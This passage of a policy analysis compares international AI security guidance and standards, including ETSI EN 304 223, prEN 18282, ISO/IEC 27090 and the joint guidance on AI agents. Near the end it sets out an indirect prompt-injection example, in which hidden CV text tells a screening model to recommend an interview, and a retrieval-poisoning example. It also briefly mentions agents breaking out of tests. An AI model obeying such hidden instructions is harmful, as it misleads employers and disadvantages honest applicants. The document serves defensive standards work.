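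The guidance on agents is the strictest. Agents pursue loosely defined goals, use outside tools and can sometimes create further agents to handle parts of a task. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists the five types of risk that the agencies identify: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Privilege risks, for example, arise when an agent has access to more than it needs. The main advice, in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), is to introduce agents cautiously, never give them broad or unrestricted access, and use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The guidance also advises organisations to consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task instead of handing it to an agent.

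In 2023 the agencies mostly explained how to build an AI system securely, but they now also advise organisations when not to use one. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Joint Guidance on AI Agent Security Carves a Path to International Standards* describes greater use of agents as a strategic imperative for many companies, so they may find this advice hard to accept. The advice is also open to interpretation, because the agencies recommend that each organisation fit the measures to its existing security model. One shop might treat automatic refunds of £20 as low-risk while another requires a person to approve them.

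The component lists go furthest towards technical interoperability. The G7 group sorts its items into seven clusters, which cover the list itself, the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. For each model, the list should give a hash value and name the algorithm that produced it, so a shop would know how to check its copy of the model even though EN 304 223 prescribes no algorithm. The list should also record the model's lineage, including any earlier model from which developers fine-tuned or distilled it.

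CISA's July 2026 list complements the G7 list. It treats the extra items that AI may need as out of scope and refers to the G7 work in a footnote. Several definitions match almost word for word, including those for a list's author, signature and timestamp, so a company that fills in those fields for one list has largely done so for the other. Britain signed only the G7 list, while India and seven other countries signed only CISA's, so the two lists together have signatories from 15 countries. Neither group chose a single file format, so a buyer may still have to convert one supplier's list before comparing it with another's.

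The October guidance deals with a problem that the 2023 guidelines hardly touched. An attacker can flood a public chatbot with requests until the organisation runs out of tokens, or run up its bill with long and complex queries. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies suggest that organisations sort their uses of AI into three tiers: cyber defence first, core business functions second, and routine work such as drafting emails last, so that routine work can slow down when demand peaks. Operators of critical infrastructure should also keep manual alternatives ready.

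### Has the group narrowed to the Five Eyes?

The number of countries signing joint documents has not fallen steadily, although 18 signed the 2023 guidelines and only five signed the agent guidance. Seven of the twelve documents in the table have signatories from outside the Five Eyes, including three of the six from 2026. The largest group signed the French-led paper in 2025, which had one more signatory country than the 2023 guidelines. The NSA had already used the narrower Five Eyes format in April 2024, five months after those guidelines.

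American, Australian, Japanese and New Zealand agencies did not sign that paper. Among documents specifically about AI that American agencies have signed, participation has fallen from 18 countries in November 2023 to 11 in January 2024 and no more than eight since. CISA's component list reached 14 countries in 2026, but it covers all software, and Britain is not among the 14.

Cooperation has split into overlapping groups. The Five Eyes write about AI deployment and agents, the G7 writes about components, and France has led a mostly European group on risk. Japan and Singapore have signed Australian-led documents, and South Korea also signed the most recent one. The lead agency seems to affect who signs, probably because agencies turn first to the partners they already work with. A small group may also agree faster, which would matter for a subject that changes as quickly as AI agents.

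Agencies also sometimes publish in parallel. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports that a guide from CISA and foreign partners on AI-driven attacks appeared alongside similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany. An organisation working in all these countries would have several documents to compare, though the alerts describe much the same threat.

28 countries have signed at least one of the documents in the table, and 17 of them are European. Ten countries first signed after 2023: Finland, Greece, India, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. Of the original 18, all but Chile and Nigeria have signed at least one later document. Israel last signed one in January 2024.

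Chile and Nigeria were the only signatories from Latin America and Africa, and neither region has taken part since. No Arab country has signed, and Singapore is the only signatory from Southeast Asia. China and Russia have signed none of the documents. China's absence matters beyond diplomacy because developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot supply models used in many other countries. But India signed both the French-led paper and CISA's component list, which suggests that a large country outside the usual alliances may join when the subject suits it.

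The group that agreed on the advice is therefore much smaller than the one that would have to accept a worldwide standard. It includes most of the countries whose agencies already cooperate closely on cybersecurity. Their agreement is evidence that the advice is reasonable, but it is little indication of whether governments with other priorities would accept it.

### Influence and uptake

The 2023 guidelines have had most of their influence through other documents. DSIT based its proposed code of practice on them, and that code later became the starting point for a European standard. The French-led paper also builds on them. By 2026 the agencies had several guidance documents they could cite. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* notes that the supply-chain document refers readers to the earlier guidance on deployment and on operational technology, as well as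 to NIST's risk framework. These references mostly show that the agencies read each other's work, but they also reduce the risk that the agencies will contradict each other.

Joint guidance can also help companies comply with laws it is not part of. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that the G7 list could help organisations meet at least some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. However, even a company that followed the list exactly would not get the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard, so it would still have to show a European regulator that it met the law.

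It is much less clear how many organisations follow the advice, because nobody certifies compliance and there are no certificate holders to count. In *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies' Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, Forrester expects organisations to adopt the agent guidance, and compares it with the Essential Eight, a set of Australian security measures. Forrester has an interest in this forecast because it promotes its own AEGIS framework as a way to put the guidance into practice. According to Cybersecurity Law Report, the guidance signals higher government expectations, which may persuade some companies to act before any law requires it.

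A survey that asked companies which document they used and what they changed because of it would provide better evidence. The effect would still be hard to isolate, because the 2023 guidelines, a customer's contract and ordinary good practice could all call for the same measure, such as restricting a chatbot's access to payment systems.

Obligations come from national rules instead. iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says* reports that Australia updated its Information Security Manual shortly before the June call to action. The manual makes security from the design stage a core principle, and Australian government agencies must follow it. The call to action only urged organisations everywhere to adopt the same principle. Other signatories could turn joint advice into rules in the same way, but each would choose its own wording, deadlines and penalties.

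Joint guidance has been more useful for cooperation between defenders. Shared codes for attacks and shared fields for components give them a common vocabulary. The American-led CISA playbook on AI incidents, developed with help from international partners, explains how companies can voluntarily share information about an attack. Agencies can do this without agreeing on what a secure product is or who should check it.

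The guidance would do little to help the chatbot company prove its security abroad. The company could tell a German customer that it followed advice endorsed by Germany's own cybersecurity agency, but it would have no test result or certificate to support the statement, because the guidance does not provide a test method for a laboratory to use. The agencies that signed the French-led paper asked policymakers to support the development of security evaluation and certification capacity "based on shared standards". Britain, Germany, India and South Korea were among the countries that signed, but the United States did not.

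## How did a British code of practice become a European standard?

Britain set out to turn the 2023 joint guidelines into requirements, and DSIT published a draft code for comment in May 2024. The final code followed in January 2025. ETSI adopted a version of it as European Standard EN 304 223 that December, just under 19 months after the first draft.

### The consultation of 2024

Anyone in any country could comment on the draft between 15 May and 9 August 2024. The UK's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% agreed with DSIT's plan, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know.

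Respondents gave a single answer on whether Britain should write a voluntary code, whether the code should lead to a global standard, and whether ETSI should develop that standard. Someone who liked the code but preferred another standards body could not answer those parts separately. The 80% therefore shows wide support for the general plan, but it is weaker evidence of support for ETSI.

The published percentages also give every response the same weight, whether it came from an individual academic or from techUK, which sent one response on behalf of its members. Most of those who contributed to techUK's response saw no need for a new national code. The NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a set of slides from 2025, lists 10 trade associations, 9 membership bodies and 5 governments among the respondents.

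Of the 72 organisations that disclosed their headquarters, 54% (about 39) were based in Britain, 26% in North America and 11% in Asia. Only 7% (five) were based elsewhere in Europe, where the text would later become a standard in more than 30 countries.

Some opponents of the plan thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the security requirements mandatory straight away. techUK was closer to the first group. It added that companies would have to use the AI code alongside a separate code for software vendors, and that combining the two as drafted would take significant effort. The government rejected both groups' objections, citing the scale of support for its approach, and kept the code voluntary.

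The consultation produced little evidence on cost. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about it, 62% expected the requirements to affect them financially or in other ways, but very few supplied figures. The government replied that it believed a successful attack would cost more than good security. That may well be true for many companies, but the consultation did not provide the data to check it.

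Respondents were also divided over whether the draft code had enough detail. Of the 107 who answered, 45% thought it did, 32% thought it did not, and 23% were unsure. The government wrongly called the 45% a majority, and even among satisfied respondents, the most common comment was a request for more detail or guidance. The government left sub-provisions out of the code to avoid making it prescriptive, and put the detail in a separate implementation guide. According to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* page, DSIT commissioned the guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos.

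### Why the government chose ETSI

DSIT had chosen ETSI before the consultation opened. Its proposal in May 2024 named ETSI and set September 2024 as the date for submitting the code, although the final version was not ready until January 2025. DSIT knew ETSI well, having led work there on earlier documents about securing AI, including one on data supply chains.

The government gave three reasons for choosing ETSI: industry has a key role there, its standards are free, and its process is usually fast. Because companies can join ETSI directly, people who build AI systems can correct requirements that would not work in practice, but they can also argue for requirements that are easy for their own companies to meet. Free access is a clearer advantage, particularly for small firms, which can read the whole text before deciding whether to follow it.

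ETSI completed a technical specification, TS 104 223, on 15 April 2025, 74 days after the British government published the code. Comparing this with ISO/IEC's four years of work on AI threats would overstate ETSI's speed, because Britain had already drafted the text and consulted on it.

Critics wanted DSIT to work through other standards bodies or to support American and European initiatives. ISO/IEC would have given countries outside Europe a vote. CEN-CENELEC writes the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act, so a text developed there could have gained legal weight. The government answered that it would continue to take part in other standards bodies, including ISO, CEN-CENELEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and to monitor their work.

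That answer did not address the complaint that there were already too many projects. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity* describes a workshop on the code at which participants from government, industry and universities raised "consultation fatigue" and the number of standards initiatives running at once. They wanted more notice and a clearer idea of how their comments would affect the result.

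### From code to European Standard

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May to August 2024 | DSIT consults on a draft code with 12 principles |
| 31 January 2025 | The government publishes the final code, with 13 principles, and the guide |
| 15 April 2025 | ETSI completes the technical specification, TS 104 223 |
| 8 September to 8 December 2025 | National standards bodies collect comments and vote on the draft European Standard |
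| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts EN 304 223 |
| 31 December 2025 | Estonia's national version takes effect |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national bodies to withdraw conflicting standards |

ETSI changed the form of the British text more than its substance. In the first nine principles, the provisions of the European Standard differ from those of the January 2025 code by only a few words, such as "the present document" in place of "this Code of Practice". The standard keeps a sentence stating that "the voluntary Code has placed expectations on Developers", although it never identifies the code. Its definition of an end-user includes consumers in general, where the British text had "UK consumers".

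The European Standard made one important change of form by moving 21 outside documents from required to optional reading. The ETSI specification of April 2025 had listed them as normative references, which a reader needs in order to apply the text. They included security frameworks from Google, Amazon and Cisco, a test version of an OpenAI policy, and a draft of a NIST framework that NIST had since replaced. Taken literally, the list would have obliged a company to follow its competitors' publications. The European Standard states that the documents are not required for conformance.

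ETSI also linked the text to EU law. The standard notes that developers can be "providers" and operators can be "deployers", two roles that have duties under the AI Act. These notes help companies work out which parts of the Act may apply to them, but they do not make EN 304 223 a harmonised standard. Estonia's catalogue entry for the ETSI text lists no related EU directive or regulation.

The implementation guide also went to ETSI and became a technical report, TR 104 128. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says the guide's example systems include a company's customer chatbot, a hospital chatbot that gives health advice and books appointments, a fraud detection system, and a law firm's research tool. The guide is optional too, so a company can claim to meet the standard without reading it.

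The government had promised to update its own code to mirror the ETSI text. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported in January that the update would come soon, but the government's page still showed no change in May 2026. The delay has little practical effect because the two texts are similar, but it could matter if ETSI revises the standard and the British code stays the same.

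### What the standard requires

EN 304 223 applies to AI systems that organisations intend to put into use, including generative AI, but not to systems that academics build only for research. Its 13 principles cover five phases of a system's life, and ETSI (2025) advertised the 72 provisions beneath them as "trackable". Of these, 49 contain "shall", and four of those also contain "should". The other 23 contain only "should".

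| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With "shall" | "Should" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4 | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5–9 | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 72 | 49 | 23 |

The standard is strictest about what happens before a system goes into use. The design and development phases account for 57 of the 72 provisions, and all six provisions on the supply chain contain "shall". Once a system is running, operators must keep logs, but the standard only recommends analysing them for signs of an attack, so an operator could meet the logging requirement without anyone reading the logs.

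The standard divides responsibility between five groups:

- Developers create or adapt a model or system.
- System operators put it to use in their own organisation or maintain it there.
- Data custodians control the data that it uses and the permissions on that data.
- End-users are the employees and consumers who use it.
- Affected entities are people or other technologies that do not necessarily use the system themselves.

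One organisation can have several of these roles. A company that sells a customer-service chatbot to shops is a developer, even if it built the chatbot on someone else's model, because adapting a model counts as development. Each shop that puts the chatbot on its website is a system operator, and its customers are end-users.

DSIT added the last group after consultation respondents pointed out that "end-user" left out people and technologies that an AI system affects without their using it. DSIT's definition is hard to follow because it describes affected entities as those "not directly affected" by AI, which presumably means those that AI affects indirectly. ETSI kept the wording.

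While national bodies were still voting on the standard, DSIT official Issy Hall wrote in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that it turns principles into "clear, testable requirements". Some provisions fit that description. For example, an auditor can easily check whether a developer publishes hashes for its models or has a policy on how outsiders can report flaws.

Other provisions are much harder to test. Developers and operators "shall ensure" that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, but the standard sets no level of resistance for an auditor to check. It states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies. Operators "shall apply controls" to the risks they find, but may consider cost and how much risk they are willing to accept. Two shops with the same chatbot could meet that requirement with very different protections,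 so counting the "shall" provisions would overstate how much the standard specifies.

### How the rules on testing changed

Principle 9, on testing, changed considerably between the draft code of May 2024 and the final code of January 2025. ETSI kept the January wording.

| Subject | Draft code | Final code and European Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developers shall test everything they release as part of a security assessment | The same |
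| Operators' part | Developers shall work with operators on testing after deployment | Operators shall test before deployment, with developers' support |
| Method | Evaluations should include red teaming or other adversarial testing | None named |
| Testers | Should have suitable skills and, where possible, be independent and external | Should be independent, with relevant technical skills |
| Benchmarking | Developers should do it throughout development | Left out |
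| Findings | Developers should share them with operators | The same |
| Model outputs | Not covered under testing | Developers should check that outputs do not let users reverse engineer the model or gain unintended influence over the system |

The biggest change is that the final text also requires each operator to test a system before using it, whereas the draft addressed this principle to developers alone. This makes sense because an operator may connect a safe model to its systems in an unsafe way. For example, a shop might let its chatbot issue refunds without limit. But a small shop may not have anyone who can run such a test, and the standard does not specify how much help the developer must give.

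DSIT dropped red teaming from its proposed global standard because some respondents thought the draft was too prescriptive and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. This gave companies little extra freedom, since the draft had only recommended red teaming and had let each company decide how to do it. As a result, countries that adopt EN 304 223 share a duty to test, but the standard does not set a common test. ETSI left the method of assessment to a companion specification, TS 104 216.

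The government also changed publishing hashes from a recommendation to a requirement, and made giving users guidance on a system's limitations a requirement too. It weakened the provision on being able to restore a system to a known good state from "shall" to "should". It added a thirteenth principle on the disposal of models and data, which the draft did not cover.

The change to the rule on public training data may be the most realistic. The draft required developers to validate that public data would not compromise their security, while the final text requires them to record where the data came from and how they used it. Since poisoning may take only a few hundred documents, hardly any developer could guarantee that a training set scraped from the web was clean. With a record, they can at least check later whether the set included a page known to be poisoned.

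### How global is the standard?

From the start, official descriptions claimed more than had been achieved. In January 2025 the UK government's *World-leading AI cyber security standard to protect digital economy* announced a "world-first cyber security standard", although the government had published only a voluntary code. In *A world first*, ETSI calls EN 304 223 the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole AI life cycle, though it acknowledges that the document is classed as a European Standard.

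National standards bodies in more than 30 European countries collected comments and voted on the standard. Britain took part through BSI, although it is outside the EU. ETSI also consults some European organisations that represent groups such as consumers and small businesses, but they cannot vote. Countries outside Europe, including the United States, India and Japan, had no vote.

ETSI also credits experts from ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and the International Telecommunication Union with contributing. It has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries (ETSI, 2026). *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, published by the Australian trade publication IDM, lists the Australian Signals Directorate, the Department of Home Affairs and the research agency CSIRO among those members, but membership doesn't show that they contributed.

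ETSI adds that hundreds of organisations and government departments, in more than 20 countries and on every continent except Antarctica, commented on the British documents behind the standard. The 2024 consultation cannot account for all of those comments, because it received only 123 responses and the government's list of their origins includes no country in Africa or South America. The wider claim probably relies on the 2023 guidelines, which agencies in Nigeria and Chile signed. Signing them did not commit either country to the 72 provisions that followed.

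Adoption is the weakest part of the claim. Estonia and Slovenia have published national versions, as members of the European system must. ETSI's article of May 2026 encourages adoption worldwide but names no country outside Europe that has adopted the standard. It mentions mappings from EN 304 223 to a NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity and to Singapore's guidelines on securing AI. ETSI made these mappings itself, so they don't show that the United States or Singapore accepts the European text.

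Countries outside Europe have adopted ETSI standards before. IDM reports that Australia's mandatory security rules for smart devices, which took effect in March 2026, are based on EN 303 645, an earlier ETSI standard for consumer devices connected to the internet. Australia had to put that standard into its own law because a vote in Europe could not give it legal force there. IDM reports no plan to do the same with EN 304 223, but ETSI announced that standard less than a year ago.

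## Do the main AI security standards agree with one another?

A company selling AI in many countries may have to compare EN 304 223 with several other documents. ISO/IEC 27090 is an international standard on threats to AI systems. CEN and CENELEC have drafted prEN 18282 to support Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. NIST has drafted a Cyber AI Profile, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has published guidelines on securing AI systems, and China has national standards for generative AI.

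Most of these documents cover the same attacks, including data poisoning and model theft. They agree much less on which systems they apply to, who has to act, and what would prove that someone has acted.

| Document | Author | Status | Scope | Legal effect | Price | Can anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | European Standard since December 2025 | AI systems intended for use, with duties for developers, operators and data custodians | None by itself | Free | Partly, because many provisions set no measurable level |
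| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | Published October 2026 | Threats specific to AI, for any organisation that develops or uses it | None | Paid | No, because it contains advice |
| prEN 18282 | CEN and CENELEC | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 | Threats specific to AI, in high-risk systems under the AI Act | None yet | Draft from €149.80 in Germany | Probably, because the draft has clauses on testing and acceptance criteria |
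| Cyber AI Profile | NIST | Preliminary draft of December 2025 | Securing AI, using AI in defence, and resisting attacks that use AI | None | Free | No, organisations assess themselves |
| Guidelines on Securing AI Systems | Singapore's Cyber Security Agency | Published October 2024 | AI systems from planning to disposal | None | Free | No |
| GB/T 45654 and related standards | China's national cybersecurity standards committee | In effect since November 2025 | Generative AI services for the public in China | Formally voluntary, but regulators use them when they assess services | Free to read | Yes, through numerical pass rates |

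### Where each document stands

ISO and IEC published standard 27090 on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a consultancy's summary, describes the standard as covering at least a dozen threats, with about a page on how each attack works, what it could lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex to the standard links the attacks to the stages of an AI system's life and to the assets at risk.

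The international standard mostly covers deliberate attacks by capable outsiders. IsecT criticises it for largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and insiders. The European standard, EN 304 223, is broader because it requires systems to withstand unexpected inputs and failures as well as attacks. For example, it covers an AI system crashing because of an accidentally malformed file, which the international standard probably does not.

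CEN and CENELEC opened the public enquiry on prEN 18282 on 7 May 2026, and German organisations could comment on the draft until 15 July. National bodies then vote, but CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result by early December. The draft's catalogue entry lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date.

The enquiry vote on prEN 18282 could settle its text. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an exceptional procedure for speeding up their AI standards, which allows them to skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry result is positive and leave the comments for the next version. If they use it for prEN 18282, the first edition will keep any weaknesses that commenters found, and companies will have to work with them until the revision.

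CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the two bodies approved a related standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in June 2026. The Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal, according to the November update of *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox. The same interval of about five months would put the citation of prEN 18282 in mid-2027, if CEN and CENELEC keep to their publication date.

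That would still be in time. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, education and border control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). But the margin for recruitment systems is only about six months, and a negative vote on the draft could use it up.

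NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The profile lists the outcomes an organisation should aim for, such as knowing which systems it has, and adds points to consider for AI. Two of its three subjects, AI in cyber defence and AI-enabled attacks, are outside the scope of EN 304 223.

Other American work goes beyond attacks on AI. NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, and MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST, the NSA and CISA have also issued ten voluntary practices for AI agents that act without instruction during training and evaluation. An agent that breaks out of a test may cause as much harm as a hacked one, but EN 304 223 has little advice on such agents because it concentrates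 on protecting the system from others.

Singapore's voluntary guidelines are closest to EN 304 223 in structure, with five stages from planning and design to end of life. A longer companion guide, also voluntary, suggests measures for each stage.

The Chinese standards differ most from the rest. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety", and GB/T 45654, a recommended standard, is largely about whether training data and answers contain material that Chinese rules prohibit. It sets pass rates for samples of the data and answers. An inspector can check these more easily than most provisions of EN 304 223, but a high score would be weak evidence that the model is protected from theft.

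### How the definitions differ

| Document | "AI system" | "Data poisoning" |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | An engineered system that generates outputs, such as forecasts or decisions, for objectives that people define | An attack that puts malicious data into training datasets |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Draws on the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, whose definition ETSI also follows | The source of the definition in prEN 18282, which changes a few words |
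| prEN 18282 | A machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs | An attack that manipulates training data, or data that the system reads or retrieves in use |
| American documents | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people define | NIST's taxonomy of attacks places it in the training stage |

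CEN-CENELEC took its definition of an AI system from the AI Act, with small changes of wording. The definition covers only systems that infer. A program that rejects job applicants who lack a driving licence, under a rule written by the employer's staff, would fit ETSI's definition because it generates decisions for an objective that people defined. It would fall outside CEN-CENELEC's draft because it infers nothing, and the AI Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people.

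This difference has limited practical effect, because most of EN 304 223 concerns models, prompts and training data, and a program with one written rule has none of them. It mainly affects the inventory that the standard requires organisations to keep, so an employer that follows both documents may have to list more systems for one than for the other.

The definitions of data poisoning change more. Suppose the same employer buys a language model that scores CVs after consulting a file of notes on what makes a good candidate. An attacker adds a false note to the file, stating that a certificate from a particular college predicts success, and applicants who hold that certificate score higher. The attacker has changed neither the training data nor the model.

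This is data poisoning under prEN 18282, because the definition includes data used "during inference or retrieval processes". The draft has five sub-clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning, and a separate clause on testing a system's resistance. The AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk areas, so the provider of the CV system would have to meet the underlying legal requirement from December 2027.

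Under EN 304 223, the same attack does not count as data poisoning, because the attacker put nothing into a training dataset. The provision on recording the sources of public training data would not help. ETSI's requirements to check data and inputs and to control access to data would give the employer some protection. But a company could test thoroughly for poisoning as ETSI defines it and never try altering the file of notes.

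The CEN-CENELEC draft and ISO/IEC 27090 are probably closer to each other. CEN-CENELEC credits its definition of poisoning to a draft of ISO/IEC 27090 and lists the words it changed. The definition's reference to retrieval is not among those changes, which suggests that the ISO/IEC draft already included it.

The differences also affect incident statistics. A German agency using the prEN 18282 definition would count the altered file as a poisoning incident, while an agency using ETSI's definition would record it in another category.

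### "Super Intelligence" in American documents

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The White House published the order as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and Hindustan Times reprinted it in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order applies to reports, websites, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. Agencies do not have to change earlier regulations, contracts or historical documents.

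The order changes the name but not what it covers. Section 3 defines Super Intelligence as the technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence (15 U.S.C. § 9401(3)), so an American guide to securing "SI" applies to an ordinary spam filter. The word usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so foreign readers might assume that such a guide concerns only future systems.

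The definition could still change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a federal definition that reflects the technology's growing capabilities. The adviser also has to assess whether the new definition should modify or replace the existing one. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most capable systems, later American documents might not cover simple models that EN 304 223 covers.

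American usage is already mixed. The order applies "to the maximum extent permitted by law", and statutes still use the old term. Giella found both terms on federal departments' websites, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". NIST's report on AI incidents uses "SI". MeriTalk places a working group on AI agents in the "NIST AI Consortium", while ExecutiveGov places what is evidently the same group in the "NIST SI Consortium". Anyone who searches American guidance for only one term will miss part of it.

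### One attack in several documents

Indirect prompt injection shows how much the documents differ in practice. An applicant to the same employer could use the trick David C described, hiding text in a CV that tells the model to recommend an interview.

EN 304 223 names this attack only in its introduction, but at least four of its requirements apply to it:

- Developers and system operators have to design the system to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs.
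- They and the data custodians have to check and clean data and inputs when they design the model, and again when they revise it.
- Where the AI connects to other systems, developers and operators may give it only the permissions that it needs, after assessing the risk.
- Developers who cannot resolve a threat have to tell the operators, who have to tell the end-users.

The last requirement may be the most useful, because developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. The company that sells the CV system would have to warn the employer, and the employer would have to warn its recruiters, who could then read a suspiciously well-scored CV themselves. The standard counts honest applicants who lose places to an applicant who cheats as affected entities, but this rule does not require anyone to tell them.

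ETSI requires testing but does not specify which injections to try or how many may succeed, so the proof of compliance it asks for is weaker than the duty it imposes. In January 2026 techUK described the companion specification on assessment, TS 104 216, as still in development.

The draft prEN 18282 describes the attack more precisely. It distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the user types the harmful instructions, from indirect prompt injection, in which they arrive through documents, web pages or other retrieved information. The CV is an example of the indirect kind. But the draft covers threats to generative AI in a single clause of about a page, while data poisoning, model poisoning, model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws each have a clause divided into prevention, detection, response, resolution and control.

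The scope of prEN 18282 does not name prompt injection, possibly because it lists the same threats as Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, the law behind the draft: poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs that cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Prompt injection does fit the draft's definition of model evasion, an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. It fits less well under "adversarial example", which the draft defines as an input with a small change, because a hidden instruction can be as long as the attacker likes.

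The draft goes further than EN 304 223 on proof of security. It covers adversarial testing, assumptions about how much the attacker knows, red teaming, acceptance criteria, and documentation of both the measures and the tests. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers can use another measure if they justify it in the technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC accepts that nobody can eliminate every risk, so a provider would not have to show that the CV system never obeys a hidden instruction.

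Other documents are much less demanding. ISO/IEC 27090 describes prompt injection and ways to detect and limit it, for both developers and users. Singapore's guidelines advise organisations to monitor and log inputs from users and other sources, which would help an employer find the suspicious CV afterwards. The joint guidance on AI agents from May 2026 instead advises organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks and never give them broad access.

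| Document | Who acts | Defence against indirect prompt injection | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Developers, operators and data custodians | Required: resist attacks, check inputs, limit permissions, pass on warnings | Tests before release and before use, with no pass mark |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | A clause on threats to generative AI, with adversarial testing | Technical documentation, with acceptance criteria |
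| ISO/IEC 27090 | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Advice on detection and mitigation | None |
| Singapore's guidelines | Organisations that adopt AI | Advice to monitor and log inputs | None |
| Joint guidance on agents | Organisations that use AI agents | Advice to restrict access and use agents for low-risk tasks | None |

Suppose a laboratory feeds the system 500 CVs with hidden instructions, and the model wrongly recommends six of them, or 1.2%. The laboratory's report would be good evidence of compliance with EN 304 223, which requires a test but sets no limit on failures. Under prEN 18282, the result would also have to meet the acceptance criteria, and 1.2% might be too high for a system that decides who gets an interview. An employer following ISO/IEC 27090 could use the report to improve its defences, but that standard has no requirement the result must meet.

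The documents do not conflict here. A company could follow all five at once by limiting permissions, checking inputs, logging them and testing the system. It would have to produce different evidence for each, but a mapping is supposed to reduce that extra work.

### How a mapping works

To map one document to another, an analyst splits both into separate requirements, looks for a counterpart in the second document to each requirement in the first, and records how the two relate. A 2024 NIST method, in Interagency Report 8477, allows five relationships: the requirements are equal, the first is part of the second, the second is part of the first, they overlap, or they are unrelated.

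A few lines of a mapping between EN 304 223 and prEN 18282 might look like this:

| EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Record where public training data came from | Clause on data poisoning | Overlap: the draft also covers data that the system retrieves in use |
| Test everything before release | Clause on verification and testing | Overlap: ETSI covers more systems, the draft covers testing in more detail |
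| Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | No clause of its own | Unrelated |
| No equivalent | Acceptance criteria for tests | Unrelated |

The second line shows why mappings depend on judgement. Someone comparing only the test methods might record ETSI's requirement as part of the draft's, while someone comparing the systems covered might record the reverse. The draft is written for high-risk AI, whereas EN 304 223 covers every AI system intended for use. "Overlap" is the safest answer, but the company must then work out what is missing.

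CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18282, leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, whereas ETSI's EN 304 223 includes some of it. A company that fully met either standard would therefore still have work to do to meet the other.

ETSI has done part of the work of mapping these standards to one another. EN 304 223 matches its five phases to the life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989, which treats design and development as a single stage. ETSI has also mapped the standard to the AI Act (in technical report TR 104 065), NIST's profile and Singapore's guidelines. If NIST's final profile differs from the draft, the mapping to it will need checking again.

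Mapping six documents directly to one another takes 15 tables (6 × 5 ÷ 2), one for each pair. If one document serves as a hub and the others map only to it, five tables are enough. Adding a seventh document would take six new tables with pairwise mapping but only one with a hub.

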